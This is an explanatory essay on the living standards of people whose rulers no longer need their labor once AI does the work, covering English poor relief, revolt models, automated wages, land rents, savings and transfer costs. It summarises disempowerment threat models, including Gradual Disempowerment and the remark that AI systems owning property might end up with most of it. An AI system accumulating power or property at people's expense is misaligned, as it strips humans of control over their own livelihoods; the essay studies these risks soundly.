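# Living standards of people whose rulers no longer need their labor

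## What rulers have needed from the people they rule

Throughout history, rulers have depended on the people they rule to grow food, pay taxes, fight and keep records, and those people could usually get something in return. Artificial intelligence (AI) might one day do all of this. The people who control it would then not need everyone else, and how well everyone else would live is an open question in political economy, the field that studies how power and wealth shape each other. Nobody has yet lived under such rulers, so the evidence comes from partial cases, such as poor relief in farming districts, states funded by oil, and groups from whom others wanted land but not labor.

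The question has three parts. Consumption covers what people eat, live in and use, including medicine and schooling. Security means nobody kills them, drives them off their land or cuts off what keeps them alive. Freedom means they can speak, organize, move about and have some say in what their rulers do. Each part needs its own estimate because people can have some of these without the others. A prisoner in a well-run jail eats every day, but a forecast based only on income would not show the prisoner's lack of freedom.

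### Who rules and who is left out

The ruling group is the people who control the AI systems, the armed force and the state, and who therefore decide how to divide what the economy produces. The excluded population is everyone else whose work and cooperation the rulers can do without. Membership doesn't depend on wealth, so the excluded population includes a retired millionaire with no say over the AI systems, but not a penniless technician whom the rulers cannot replace.

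Bargaining power is the ability to get better terms by withholding something the other side needs or by threatening to harm it. A transfer is income, goods or services that people receive without giving work in return.

Who belongs to the ruling group and who is excluded depends on the case. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2006) write that the elite was roughly the rich in nineteenth-century Britain and Argentina, and white people in South Africa. If a dictator commanded an army automated with AI, the ruling group might be the dictator, some relatives and a few hundred officials and engineers, which would exclude nearly every citizen.

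The owners of AI companies might instead end up with the most power. *The benevolence of the butcher*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a scenario in which about 10,000 owners trade the goods their machines make with one another and leave everyone else to fend for themselves. But owners alone are not quite a ruling group, because as long as a government can tax or jail them, they share power with whoever controls it.

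A third possibility is that the voters of one rich country keep control of its AI and pay themselves a dividend. The ruling group would then formally include hundreds of millions of people, and the excluded would be foreigners. The LessWrong post raises this worry about a proposal by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for a fund of company shares that would pay an income to all Americans. Americans are about 4 percent of humanity, and American companies might by then have captured the value of jobs in other countries too. But unlike a dictator's subjects, foreigners have their own governments, a few of which have nuclear weapons. An estimate for "the excluded population" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies which of these cases it describes.

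### Work, and the English parish

Rulers have mainly needed work, tax revenue, soldiers and police, administrators, information and consent from the people they rule. Work is the most obvious of these, and English parish relief shows how much people could gain when rulers needed their work.

From 1601 English law required each parish to tax its property owners to support its poor. For the first century and a half most of the money went to old people, orphans and widows. Spending then rose from 1.0 percent of GDP in 1748–50 to 2.7 percent in 1818–20, and in the south and east a growing share went to working-age men. George Boyer, a labor economist at Cornell University, attributes part of the increase to the interests of the farmers who ran the parishes.

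Grain farmers needed many workers at harvest and few in winter. A laborer with nothing to live on in January might leave for a town and be gone by harvest. According to Boyer's essay for Econlib, an economics website, a farmer had three ways to keep him: offer a yearlong contract, pay a harvest wage high enough to last the family through the winter, or hire him by the day and let parish relief support him in the slack months. Relief appealed to the farmer because shopkeepers, artisans and family farmers paid part of the bill. Large farmers could use relief this way because the voting rules gave big property holders up to six votes each in parish elections.

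Regional differences in relief fit this explanation. In the grain-growing south, 15 to 23 percent of people received relief in 1802–03, compared with less than 10 percent in the north. Fewer able-bodied laborers drew relief where farmers kept livestock and wanted the same workers all year. In 1834 Parliament reduced the farmers' power over the system, and real relief spending per head was 43 percent lower in 1841 than in 1831.

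The farmers' need for labor was not the only difference between the regions. Farm laborers in the grain counties had also become poorer (their real wages fell by about 19 percent between 1767–70 and 1795), so some of the extra relief met greater need. Boyer also reports a rival view, from the historian Steven King, that the regions had different attitudes to welfare. Relief also went to the old and the widowed. In 1696 it already cost a little under 1 percent of national income, and most of the people who got it were never going to work a harvest. The farmers' need for labor probably explains a good part of the rise in relief after 1696, but it does not explain why so much was already being spent by then.

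What would AI have to do to end this sort of dependence? It would have to cover the peaks. A farmer who needed a man for a few weeks had a reason to see him fed for fifty-two, so an economy that runs without people on most days but calls on them in emergencies still leaves them something to bargain with. How many people it calls on matters as well. If the remaining tasks occupy five thousand specialists, the rulers can look after five thousand specialists. (What people could earn in a fully automated economy is a separate matter from whether anyone needs them.)

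### Taxes, soldiers, officials, information and consent

A government that taxes its citizens' incomes collects more when those incomes rise, so it has a reason to help them prosper. According to Luke Drago's *The Intelligence Curse* (January 2025), this leads to schools, roads, courts that protect property, some freedom of speech, and a safety net for people who take risks. Taxpayers can also refuse to pay. Charles I governed England without a Parliament for eleven years, until in 1640 he had to call one to pay for a war against the Scots. By early 1641 Parliament had won a law requiring the crown to summon it at least every three years. The people who gained most were those with property to tax, which is typical, since the benefits go to whoever has what rulers need.

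AI would end this dependence once taxes on a few AI companies, or income from state-owned machines, could fund everything the government does, much as oil revenue does in some states today. Most governments are a long way from that. In 2022, by Drago's figures, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and only 6.5 percent in the United States.

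Armies and police forces are made up of people with families. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes two ways this restrains a government. Soldiers may overthrow a government, or stand aside while somebody else does, if it does too much harm to the part of the population they come from, and individual soldiers can refuse orders. Governments have also openly rewarded mass armies. In 1918, near the end of a war that Britain had fought with millions of conscripts and volunteers, Parliament gave the vote to almost all men over 21, and to those aged 19 or over who had served in the war.

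Automated weapons and surveillance would make soldiers unnecessary only if they could find opponents, guard buildings and hold streets under the command of very few people. Other machines would also have to repair and resupply them. A ruler whose drone army relied on fifty thousand mechanics would still need their cooperation, because they could refuse to work.

Administrators also restrain rulers by not fully carrying out their orders. The English relief law of 1834, for example, was meant to stop parishes from supporting able-bodied men at home and to make the men enter workhouses, where conditions were deliberately unpleasant. Many local boards evaded the rule, largely because workhouses cost more, and the poor were therefore treated better than the law intended. Historians disagree about how widespread the evasion was. One study that Boyer cites, of three London parishes and six provincial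 towns around 1850, found that most people who received relief still got it outside the workhouse.

AI would remove this check if it could assess cases, issue payments and carry out penalties without an official who could refuse. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that once AI has replaced the people in government, nobody will be left to refuse or delay illegal or undemocratic orders. Rulers' dependence on officials may be one of the easier kinds to end, since so much of the work is reading and writing documents.

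Rulers also need to know what is going on. Subordinates hide bad news, and a government that punishes everyone who complains soon hears very little. Mikhail Gorbachev loosened Soviet censorship in the second half of the 1980s partly because managers and local officials were covering up failures, and citizens got a freer press as a result. An AI system that read sensors, payments and private messages could alert rulers to a failed harvest or a plot even if no one were free to talk about it. The system would have to be accurate, and rulers would have to believe its reports of bad news.

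Finally, rulers have needed people's consent, which costs less than force. Most people pay their taxes and obey the police without being forced to, and rulers have spent money to keep it that way. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) takes Otto von Bismarck as the model case. In the 1880s the German chancellor gave workers social insurance while banning the socialist party that was competing for their loyalty. Some rulers have even refused labor-saving machines. *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) repeats the old story of the Roman emperor Vespasian, who rewarded an engineer for an inexpensive way to move heavy columns but declined to use it, saying "you must let me feed my poor commons". Elizabeth I gave a similar answer to the inventor of a knitting machine.

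Rulers' need for consent depends on their other needs. When a population withdraws consent, it hurts its rulers because workers strike, people stop paying taxes and soldiers refuse to shoot. If machines provide the labor, revenue and military force, withdrawing consent no longer hurts rulers unless people can still threaten a revolt that might work.

Sellers need buyers for what they offer in exchange, which for most buyers is money they earned by working. People often add customers to the list of what rulers need, because consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP. But if rulers hand out $100 in cash and then sell people $100 worth of bread and clothes, the rulers get the cash back and lose the bread and clothes. The 10,000 owners in the LessWrong post could sell to one another instead.

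### The revolt constraint

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) introduced the standard model of rulers who share because they fear revolt. The core of the model, given below, follows Acemoglu's lecture slides, *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence* (2026).

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, of which the rich get 70 and everyone else gets 30. In this model a revolt always succeeds, but the fighting permanently destroys part of the economy, and the rebels divide what is left. If it destroys 40 percent, the rebels get 60 instead of 30. They gain from a revolt whenever the share going to the rich is larger than the fraction destroyed (here 70 percent against 40). The rich would lose everything, so they hand over just enough to remove that gain, which here is 30 and brings everyone else up to 60. If a revolt would destroy 80 percent of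 the economy, the rebels would get 20 instead of 30, and the rich would hand over nothing.

This account leaves out the economic cost of taxation and treats the threat as permanent. In the full model, the threat comes and goes, and rulers who promised support in a dangerous year have no reason to keep paying once the danger passes. On this theory, that is why frightened elites sometimes gave people the vote and not just money.

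AI could change two of the numbers. It could take away the 30 that people earn for themselves, and it could lower the chance that a revolt succeeds, which the model sets at 100 percent. Call that chance p, and assume for now that rebels who fail lose everything they had. A revolt is then worth p × 60 on average, and people end up with the larger of two amounts:

amount received = what they earn themselves, or p × (1 − fraction destroyed) × total output

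The table shows this calculation, still assuming that revolt destroys 40 percent. The last column also assumes that failed rebels suffer a punishment they would pay 5 to avoid.

| Chance that a revolt succeeds | People still earn 30 | People earn nothing | People earn nothing, and failure brings punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 50% | 30 | 30 | 27.5 |
| 10% | 30 | 6 | 1.5 |
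| 1% | 30 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0% | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The top row is perhaps surprising. People who are certain to win a revolt get 60 whether or not anyone wants their labor, because the threat of revolt sets the amount and wages only change how much of it must come as a transfer. Losing work matters further down the table. Wages keep the amounts in the first column above a minimum, but without them the amount falls toward zero as the chance of success falls. With the punishment added, it reaches zero when the chance is still about 7.7 percent.

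How much rulers have to pay depends partly on what happens to rebels who fail. If failed rebels ended up no worse off than before, any chance of success would make revolt worth trying, and the rulers would have to keep paying 60 until that chance was zero. So surveillance lowers what the rulers have to pay even if it only identifies rebels afterwards and lets the rulers cut off their support. The amounts are shares of output, so a tiny share does not have to mean poverty. In an economy a hundred times larger, 0.6 percent of output would equal 60 percent of today's output.

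Rulers can also spend money on lowering p, and *Automation and Repression* is about that choice. In its model, a revolt succeeds if the fraction of potential rebels who join exceeds a threshold. The threshold represents the regime's strength, and nobody knows it exactly. It can be higher than one, in which case the revolt fails even if every potential rebel joins. A fully automated army would presumably raise the threshold above one.

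Acemoglu and colleagues find that a state acting for the owners of capital prefers repression to sharing unless the threat of revolt is quite weak or there is very little capital. This is because repression costs a roughly fixed share of output, while the transfers needed to keep people quiet grow as machines take over more of the work. Using the numbers above, suppose that a security force able to make revolt hopeless costs 8 out of 100. If a revolt has an even chance of succeeding, the rulers would have to hand over 30 to prevent it, so force is cheaper. If the chance is one in ten, they would have to hand over only 6, so they share instead. If AI brings the cost of the security force down to 1, force is cheaper whenever the chance of a successful revolt is above one in sixty.

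That is theory, and the historical cases the paper mentions are mixed. The Mexican state repressed miners who feared losing their jobs to machines. American authorities responded to the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943 by finding new ways to compensate the workers. Brazil used some repression and some compensation in response to protests over land in the 1990s.

The revolt constraint itself fits the record reasonably well for the period it was meant to explain. *Crisis without Collapse* cites research by Aidt and Jensen on Europe between 1820 and 1938, which found that countries tended to extend the vote when there were signs of revolutionary threat. Britain widened its electorate in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to almost 19 percent in 1927, and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.627 in 1871 to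 0.443 in 1901.

But the same pattern could have arisen because the elite's values changed, because its factions were competing for new supporters, or because the middle class pushed for change. Acemoglu and Robinson allow that each probably played some part, but hold that fear of revolution was the main cause in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. The more that changed values explain the pattern, the less a collapse in p would matter.

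Unrest that alarms rulers but has no chance of defeating them can leave people worse off. In 1830–31, farm laborers rioted in English parishes where farmers had brought in threshing machines. These Captain Swing riots helped persuade the government to appoint a commission on the poor laws, which led to the harsher law of 1834.

### How the argument reached AI

Four pieces written between 2023 and early 2025 gave the AI version of this worry its present form. *The benevolence of the butcher* takes its title from Adam Smith's observation that the butcher provides our dinner out of self-interest, not kindness. The post argues that owners always needed workers because earlier machines multiplied what a worker could do but produced nothing without one. It says that machines that replace workers end this dependence. Strikes and revolts then become pointless, according to the post, because nobody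 wants the labor and a robot army will shoot without hesitation.

In December 2024 Rudolf Laine extended the argument to states. Laine wrote that labor-replacing AI gives society less reason to care about people and makes those who already hold power more effective and harder to dislodge. Laine thought governments might well hand out an income, and worried less about hunger than about a ruling caste that nobody could ever displace.

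In January 2025 Drago, building on Laine, named the problem the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, the disputed finding that countries rich in oil or minerals do worse than others. Drago argues that powerful actors care about ordinary people because they produce taxes or profits and because they affect who stays in power. In one of Drago's examples, a company hires junior analysts every year until an AI agent does the same work for $10,000, at least 80 percent less than a person costs. The company then stops hiring, and in time nobody has a financial reason to pay for the schools that trained the analysts.

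*Gradual Disempowerment*, from the same month, describes how people could lose power without anyone planning it or seizing control. Competition pushes companies and governments to replace people with AI, and each replacement makes the next one easier. Kulveit and colleagues also see a problem with the obvious remedy of supporting everyone out of taxes on AI. The state would no longer rely on citizens for revenue, and citizens would depend on the state for income, so leverage would pass from citizens to the state.

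*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios leave out too much politics. It argues that people who see what is happening to them organize, and can change how a technology is used long before it is finished. It also says that *Gradual Disempowerment* discusses open conflict only briefly and assumes that an AI-equipped security force would contain it. The objection seems fair about how people would lose power but weaker about where they would end up, since resistance has to succeed while people can still withhold something their rulers need.

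The other gap is in the step from incentives to behavior. All four pieces give good grounds for thinking that one reason to treat people well would disappear. But Drago expects powerful actors to stop investing in people altogether, which follows only if they have no other strong enough reason to continue. People with power do sometimes give to those who can do nothing for them, as they did to the widows on parish relief. We can't deduce how much they give or how reliably, so we have to check the evidence.

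### A checklist for dependence

Human work is still in demand. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2025), US unemployment was 4.6 percent in November 2025, and health care and construction were adding jobs.

The question for an imagined future is what would happen if the whole excluded population stopped cooperating. Averaging the answers would be a mistake, because a single thing that rulers badly need from millions of people can protect all of them, even if rulers need nothing else from them. Something rulers need from only a few thousand people protects only those few thousand.

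1. Who exactly is in the ruling group, and are the excluded its own citizens, foreigners or both?
2. What work would stop within a month, counting harvests, breakdowns and emergencies? How many people does that work take? (Labor's share of national income is a rough guide. It has stayed near 60 percent in the United States for a century.)
3. How much government revenue comes from what people earn by working? Taxes on money that the state itself handed out do not count.
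4. Could the rulers put down a general uprising with machines alone, including the repairs and the resupply? If not, who could refuse?
5. How many people have to go along with a cruel order before it takes effect?
6. Would the rulers find out about a failed harvest or a conspiracy if nobody felt free to speak?
7. What is the chance that a revolt succeeds, how much would survive it, and what do rebels lose if they fail?
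8. Could the excluded, or their governments, wreck something the rulers value even though they could not win?
9. How long would it take the rulers to replace whatever people withhold, and could people hold out for that long?

In a hypothetical country, AI companies pay nearly all the taxes and do nearly all the work, but the army still recruits 200,000 young people a year from ordinary families. The answers to questions 2 and 3 are bad for the population. The answer to question 4 is good, and it may be enough to protect people for now, because the recruits' parents are among those the government would have to mistreat. If the army then replaces the recruits with machines, people lose this last strong protection, possibly within a few years and without any change in the law or in what they have to live on.

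## What people could earn or grow without help from the rulers

Suppose rulers no longer need people's work and give them nothing, but leave them alone. Nobody takes people's homes or fields, and the courts still protect what they own. They could then work for anyone who would hire them, grow and make things for one another, or live on their savings. The living standard they could reach this way is a minimum, because anything the rulers chose to give would add to it.

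### What an hour of work is worth

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo asks what would happen to wages once computers could do every kind of work. In his model, a task takes either an hour of a person's time or a certain amount of compute, which includes computing power and the energy and machines that go with it. The economy cannot keep growing without more of the bottleneck tasks, such as producing food and energy, but it can grow without more of the supplementary ones, such as live performance and hospitality. Restrepo assumes that the compute needed for each task eventually stops falling and that the supply of compute grows without limit.

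There are only so many people, so a growing economy has to use computers for every bottleneck. After that, hiring a person is a way of saving compute. If an accountant's hour saves 1,000 units of compute, and each unit could produce 2 cents' worth of goods elsewhere, the hour is worth $20:

wage = compute needed to do the same work × value of one unit of compute

People earn the most from whichever of their tasks would take the most compute to automate. Supplementary work that people still do pays less than the compute needed to automate it would cost, since employers would automate it if wages were higher.

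Labor's share of income then falls toward zero even though the wage does not. Suppose all human work is equivalent to 100 units of compute, and the economy also has 100 units of actual compute. Workers get half of all income. If compute grows to 9,900 units, they get 1 percent, but each earns exactly as much as before. Restrepo's figures are more extreme. A human brain performs perhaps 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, so eight billion brains perform at most about 10^28, while long-run estimates for computers go as high as 10^54. At that level, labor's share would be less than one part in 10^26.

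We can therefore infer almost nothing about how workers live from a labor share near zero. In the United States the share fell while wages rose. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that its fall accounted for about 16 percent of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because automation raised output by more than it cut workers' share of it. But their estimate comes from an economy in which workers got around 60 percent of income, so it is a poor guide to one in which they get almost none.

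Restrepo also shows that average wages would end up at least as high as they were before AI. Suppose a few thousand workers moved to a zone without AI and produced what they used to. In a competitive economy, this could not raise total output, or somebody would already have moved them. The workers must therefore be earning at least as much where they are. Restrepo still expects some people's pay to drop abruptly when computers take over the last task that only they could do.

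The wage depends on the model's assumptions. It stays high if reproducing human work remains expensive or if people become more productive. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) finds that labor income can survive even as the tasks that need people dwindle to nothing, if technology or more machinery raises workers' productivity enough. The wage is low if AI becomes very efficient. It may also buy little if land and energy are scarce, a case that Restrepo's proof excludes by assuming that only compute and human skill are scarce.

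### When the price halves every year

Suppose the computing needed to replace an hour of someone's work costs $20, and that this cost halves every year. No employer will pay the person more than the computing costs. Suppose too that the person works 2,000 hours a year and that a bare living costs $1,100 a year, or about $3 a day.

| Year | Highest hourly pay | Pay for the year | Bare livings it buys, if prices stay the same | Bare livings it buys, if prices of necessities halve every two years |
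|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20.00 | $40,000 | 36 | 36 |
| 2 | $5.00 | $10,000 | 9.1 | 18 |
| 4 | $1.25 | $2,500 | 2.3 | 9.1 |
| 6 | $0.31 | $625 | 0.57 | 4.5 |
| 8 | $0.08 | $156 | 0.14 | 2.3 |
| 10 | $0.02 | $39 | 0.04 | 1.1 |
| 12 | $0.005 | $10 | 0.01 | 0.57 |

How long a year's pay covers a bare living depends on the prices of food and shelter as well as the wage. If those prices stay the same, the pay falls short after a little more than five years, and working 3,000 hours a year instead of 2,000 would delay this by only seven months. If AI halves the prices every two years, the pay is enough for about ten years. If it halves them every year, the pay always buys the same amount.

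In Restrepo's model, the halving stops at some point. If it stopped after three years, the person would earn $2.50 an hour from then on, or $5,000 a year, which is very little to live on in Ohio but more than four times the cost of a bare living. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett (2025) thinks the halving could continue until the wage is little more than the cost of the AI's energy. A machine that did the same work on 100 watts, about what a human body uses, would use one cent of electricity an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. In the example, the wage would fall to that level after eleven years.

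Falling pay slows automation because employers gain less by replacing workers. But *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) points out that workers can keep their jobs this way and still earn little more than the cost of the AI that would replace them. Employers may insist on paying less than the AI costs, because a person also needs tools, a place to work and someone to check the results.

### Comparative advantage, and the horse

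Economists often answer worries about people whose labor is no longer needed with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. The gains depend on how much of one thing each party has to give up to produce another.

*Learning more from horse employment history*, a post on LessWrong, gives the example of a horse that can plow 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles of freight, and a tractor that can plow 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but the farmer gives up 10 ton-miles of hauling for each acre the tractor plows, and only 5 for each acre the horse plows. So a farmer with three acres to plow should have the horse plow one of them, which lets the tractor haul another 10 ton-miles.

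If those 10 ton-miles earn 50 cents and the horse costs 40 cents a day to keep, the farmer keeps the horse. If more tractors push the price of hauling down so that 10 ton-miles earn only 30 cents, the horse still has a comparative advantage in plowing, but it costs more to keep than it brings in.

As long as machine time costs anything, a person who saves some of it is worth a wage above zero, but comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that the wage will buy enough food. It doesn't guarantee that now. A comment on *AGI will not make labor worthless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that around 20 percent of people in Africa are undernourished and 78 percent cannot afford a healthy diet, though all of them have a comparative advantage in something.

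American farms had 26.7 million horses and mules in 1918. By 1960 they had fewer than 3 million draft animals, according to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001). Earlier predictions that horses would disappear had been wrong. Railways replaced long-distance coaches, but passengers and freight still had to get to the station, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Tractors, unlike trains, improved until they could do almost everything a farm horse did. They supplied about 11 percent of the pulling power on American farms in 1920, 65 percent in 1940 and 97 percent in 1960. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, which made horses cheaper to keep, but not by enough to stop farmers from replacing them. By 1956, two-thirds of the farms that still worked horses or mules did so on fewer than ten days a year, according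 to *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959).

The comparison with horses misleads mainly because horses owned nothing. A horse could not buy a field or hold shares in a tractor company, so once its work was worth less than its keep, its life depended on how the farmer felt about it. Those feelings made some difference. In 1940 only 6 percent of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms went to federally inspected slaughterhouses, although by 1956 nearly half did. People can own things and hire one another. AI could also make nearly everything a person needs cheaper, whereas tractors made hay cheaper but probably did little to reduce the cost of stables, vets and the farmer's time.

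The land that once fed horses is a better guide. American farmers used 93 million acres of cropland to feed horses and mules in 1915, and 5 million by 1960. They had switched the rest to growing food and fiber for people, who could pay for it.

### Trading with one another

People with no role in the machine economy might still be able to trade among themselves. Farmers, bakers and teachers would still have their skills, and each would still want what the others provide. Restrepo's zone without AI is a precise version of this idea. If compute and human skill were the only scarce things, they could always fall back on roughly the living standard they had before.

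But the baker needs grain and the grain needs land, which the machine economy can use too. Restrepo accepts that the proof fails once other resources are scarce, but expects the damage to be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Barnett is more worried, and uses a standard formula to show why:

output = technology × labor^a × capital^b × land^c, where a + b + c = 1

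The exponents are the shares of income that go to workers, owners of capital and landowners. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, puts the share going to all natural resources at about 5 percent, so c is 0.05 here. If AI multiplies both labor and capital by 1,000 while land and technology stay the same, wages fall by only 29 percent, which better technology could easily make up. But the rent on land rises about 700-fold, so an hour's pay rents a thousandth as much land as before. General improvements in technology don't change that ratio, because in this formula they raise wages and rents by the same proportion. Growing more food per hectare or growing it without fields would help.

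Wages would fall further if AI workers multiplied faster than the factories and railways they use. If a is 0.6, ten times as much labor with no additional capital would cut wages by 60 percent. Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He stresses that people might still live well on dividends, welfare or charity even if their wages fell that low.

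A solar company might pay such rents for a wheat field. The figures here are rough, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. A hectare that yields 3.5 tonnes of wheat at $220 a tonne brings in $770 a year. With solar panels on it, the same hectare might generate 800 megawatt-hours a year, which would sell for $28,000 at $35 each, about 36 times as much. Panels cost far more than seed, but even if equipment and upkeep took 90 percent of the money, the company could pay $2,800 a year for the land, while a wheat farmer who worked for nothing and had no other costs could pay only $770.

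That hectare of wheat provides enough calories for about thirteen people. They would each have to pay around $215 to match the solar company's rent. The person in year six of the example, who earns $625, could still just afford that. If panels became almost free while electricity kept its price, the rent could approach $28,000, or more than $2,100 each, and they would lose the field. The same hectare covered in panels could run about 900 machines drawing 100 watts each.

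At today's scale, solar panels are far from crowding out crops. The world uses roughly 30,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, and panels could supply all of it from less than 40 million hectares, a little over 2 percent of today's cropland. Deserts are also cheaper than wheat fields, so panels would mostly go there first. Electricity use would have to grow about fortyfold before panels took up as much land as crops do. That would take 125 years at 3 percent growth a year, but only a little over five years if the machine economy doubled every year.

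High rents benefit landowners. Restrepo notes that wages and land rents combined would still rise, because people own land as well as their labor. This is true of people as a group, but those without land could still lose. A family that owned ten hectares could lease them for $28,000 a year and buy its food, while the laborer who used to work there would lose the job and receive no rent. A separate economy would therefore work best for a community that owned its land and refused to sell, though every landowner in it would be tempted by the price outsiders would pay.

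It would also need energy for tractors, fertilizer and winter heating, and it would have to trade goods that outsiders wanted for anything it could not produce. In practice, it would depend on the rulers' courts and police to keep thieves and squatters off the land, and people would have to trust the rulers not to take the land themselves.

### Savings, homes and shares

Trammell and Patel say that accumulating capital tended to raise wages as long as machines needed workers. Once machines can run without workers, it no longer does, and income goes increasingly to people who own assets.

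About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they have. The richest 1 percent of American households hold 54 percent of the public shares that households own, the next 9 percent hold 39 percent, and the poorer half holds 1 percent. Housing makes up about half of what the poorer half owns, and it is of little use for making chips or robots. The median American house costs as much as 400 acres of Montana pasture, so a buyer pays mostly for the building and for living near other people. If people no longer needed to live near jobs, much of that price might disappear, though the house would still provide shelter.

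People could get more from owning shares. Suppose that all US output, about $30 trillion a year, went to owners of capital, that they spent all of it, and that ownership followed the present pattern for public shares. The poorer half of Americans, around 170 million people, would get 1 percent, or about $1,800 each a year. If the economy grew tenfold, they would average about $18,000 each, but most of them would probably get nothing, because 42 percent of Americans own no shares. Even those with shares might miss much of the growth, because small investors can seldom buy into private firms, which now hold 19 percent of US corporate capital, up from 8 percent in 2000.

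People in poor countries are in a worse position. Their economies have been catching up by importing machines for underused workers to use, and Trammell and Patel expect this to slow or end once machines can run without workers. Even if the poorest countries owned all of the world's natural resources, their share of global income would probably stay around 5 percent for a long time.

People might be able to live on much smaller savings if returns rose. An income of $20,000 a year takes $400,000 in savings at a 5 percent annual return, but only $40,000 at 50 percent. But people would need to still have the $40,000 when returns rose. Someone who loses a job with that much saved and spends $20,000 a year runs out of money in two years. Trammell and Patel think that families who spend their capital in such a world would find it almost impossible to get it back.

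Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, argues that wages may hold up better than this. For labor's share to reach zero, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people, or the return on capital must stay high enough forever to cover wear and obsolescence plus the 3 to 5 percent that savers want in return for waiting. Fast progress makes the second condition harder to meet because last year's machines lose their value sooner. Albrecht thinks capital's share might level off at 60 or 70 percent. This is a good objection to the claim that labor's share must vanish, but it is less reassuring about the minimum a person could earn, since someone can go hungry in an economy where workers as a whole get 30 percent of income.

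In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz grants that the conclusions follow but doubts the unstated assumption that everyone will keep respecting property claims, however large, after AI has changed everything else. If AI systems can own property, they may end up with most of it. People with neither capital nor useful labor would then live on charity or die, although Mowshowitz adds that a very small tax could keep them all in comfort.

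The doubt about property applies more to shares than to a potato field. A family can eat from its own field as long as nobody interferes, but a shareholder depends on a company to pay dividends and largely on a court to enforce missed payments. Rulers who controlled both the company and the court could cut off this income without sending anyone to seize property. Income from shares is therefore only partly independent of the rulers, and the floor should be estimated both with and without it.

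What people could earn or grow without help should also be worked out person by person. In year six of the example, if a bare living still costs $1,100, a renter with no savings earns $625 and is $475 short. A renter with $10,000 in shares that pay 5 percent gets another $500 and has $25 to spare. A couple who own a median house, worth $411,000, pay no rent, but a property tax of 1 percent would cost them $4,110 a year, more than three times what the two of them could earn. Averaging these households would hide the renter who cannot afford a bare living. For the quarter of Americans who own nothing, it is safest to assume that they could not earn or grow enough to survive, even if the average person could live comfortably on wages, rents and dividends.

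## What comfort for everyone would cost, and how much goodwill it takes

People who own nothing and cannot earn a living would need transfers to survive. In a much larger economy, those transfers might be so cheap that rulers would hardly notice them. Supporting N people at a living standard of c dollars a year takes this share of total output Y:

share of output = N × c / Y

World output was about $118 trillion in 2025, according to the World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026). The US Census Bureau, in *World Population Day* (2026), projected 8.2 billion people for July 2026. An equal split would give each person about $14,400 a year.

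| Yearly living standard for everyone | Total cost per year | Share of today's output | Share if output is 100 times larger | Share if output is 1,000 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $82 trillion | 69% | 0.69% | 0.069% |
| $500,000 | $4,100 trillion | 3,464% | 35% | 3.5% |

At 3 percent annual growth, output would take about 156 years to grow a hundredfold. If AI doubled output every year, it would take less than seven years.

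The table uses today's prices, so $10,000 means what $10,000 buys now. If the machine economy drove up land prices, as in the wheat-field example, feeding and housing someone could take a larger share than the table shows. Some output also has to go into new machines. In an economy that doubles every year, a dollar invested in machines today could become about $1,000 in ten years, so even well-meaning rulers might keep putting off giving.

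A government could pay everyone a modest income long before output grew a hundredfold. In *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, Nayebi (2025) estimates that the United States could fund a transfer worth 11 percent of GDP, around $9,700 per person, once AI is roughly five to seven times as productive as today's automation at the tasks machines can do. This assumes the government collects about 15 percent of the income from AI. If it collected 33 percent, it could fund the transfer sooner, when AI was only about 3.2 times as productive.

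### The argument from abundance

Laine used a similar calculation in 2024 to explain why hunger was not the main worry. Laine imagined that AI made Americans immensely rich, their government did nothing for the rest of the world, and American billionaires spent 1 percent of their wealth on foreigners. By Laine's estimate, the billionaires' wealth would have to double 16 times, or grow roughly 70,000-fold, before that 1 percent could give everyone on Earth $500,000.

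The estimate is easy to reconstruct. Giving $500,000 to each of 8.2 billion people would cost $4,100 trillion. For that to be 1 percent of their wealth, the billionaires would need $410,000 trillion. They had $6.7 trillion at the end of 2024, according to the Institute for Policy Studies' *Richest 15 U.S. centi-billionaires see wealth surge 33 percent to $3.2 trillion* (2026). Their wealth would have to grow about 61,000-fold, which is just under 16 doublings. A year later they had $8.1 trillion, which lowers the requirement to about 51,000-fold. Laine's $500,000 is a single gift, whereas the table shows yearly income. Invested at 5 percent, the gift would yield $25,000 a year.

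How soon billionaires would reach the target depends much more on how fast their wealth grows than on what share they give. Giving 10 percent instead of 1 percent would get them there only about three doublings sooner. Sixteen doublings would take eight years if their wealth doubled every six months, but about 375 years if it grew 3 percent a year.

The blogger Scott Alexander made a bolder version of the argument in early 2026, in the Astral Codex Ten post *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He told readers they would be fine even if a few oligarchs captured everything. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10 percent of his wealth, so Alexander argued that the worst they could expect was a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

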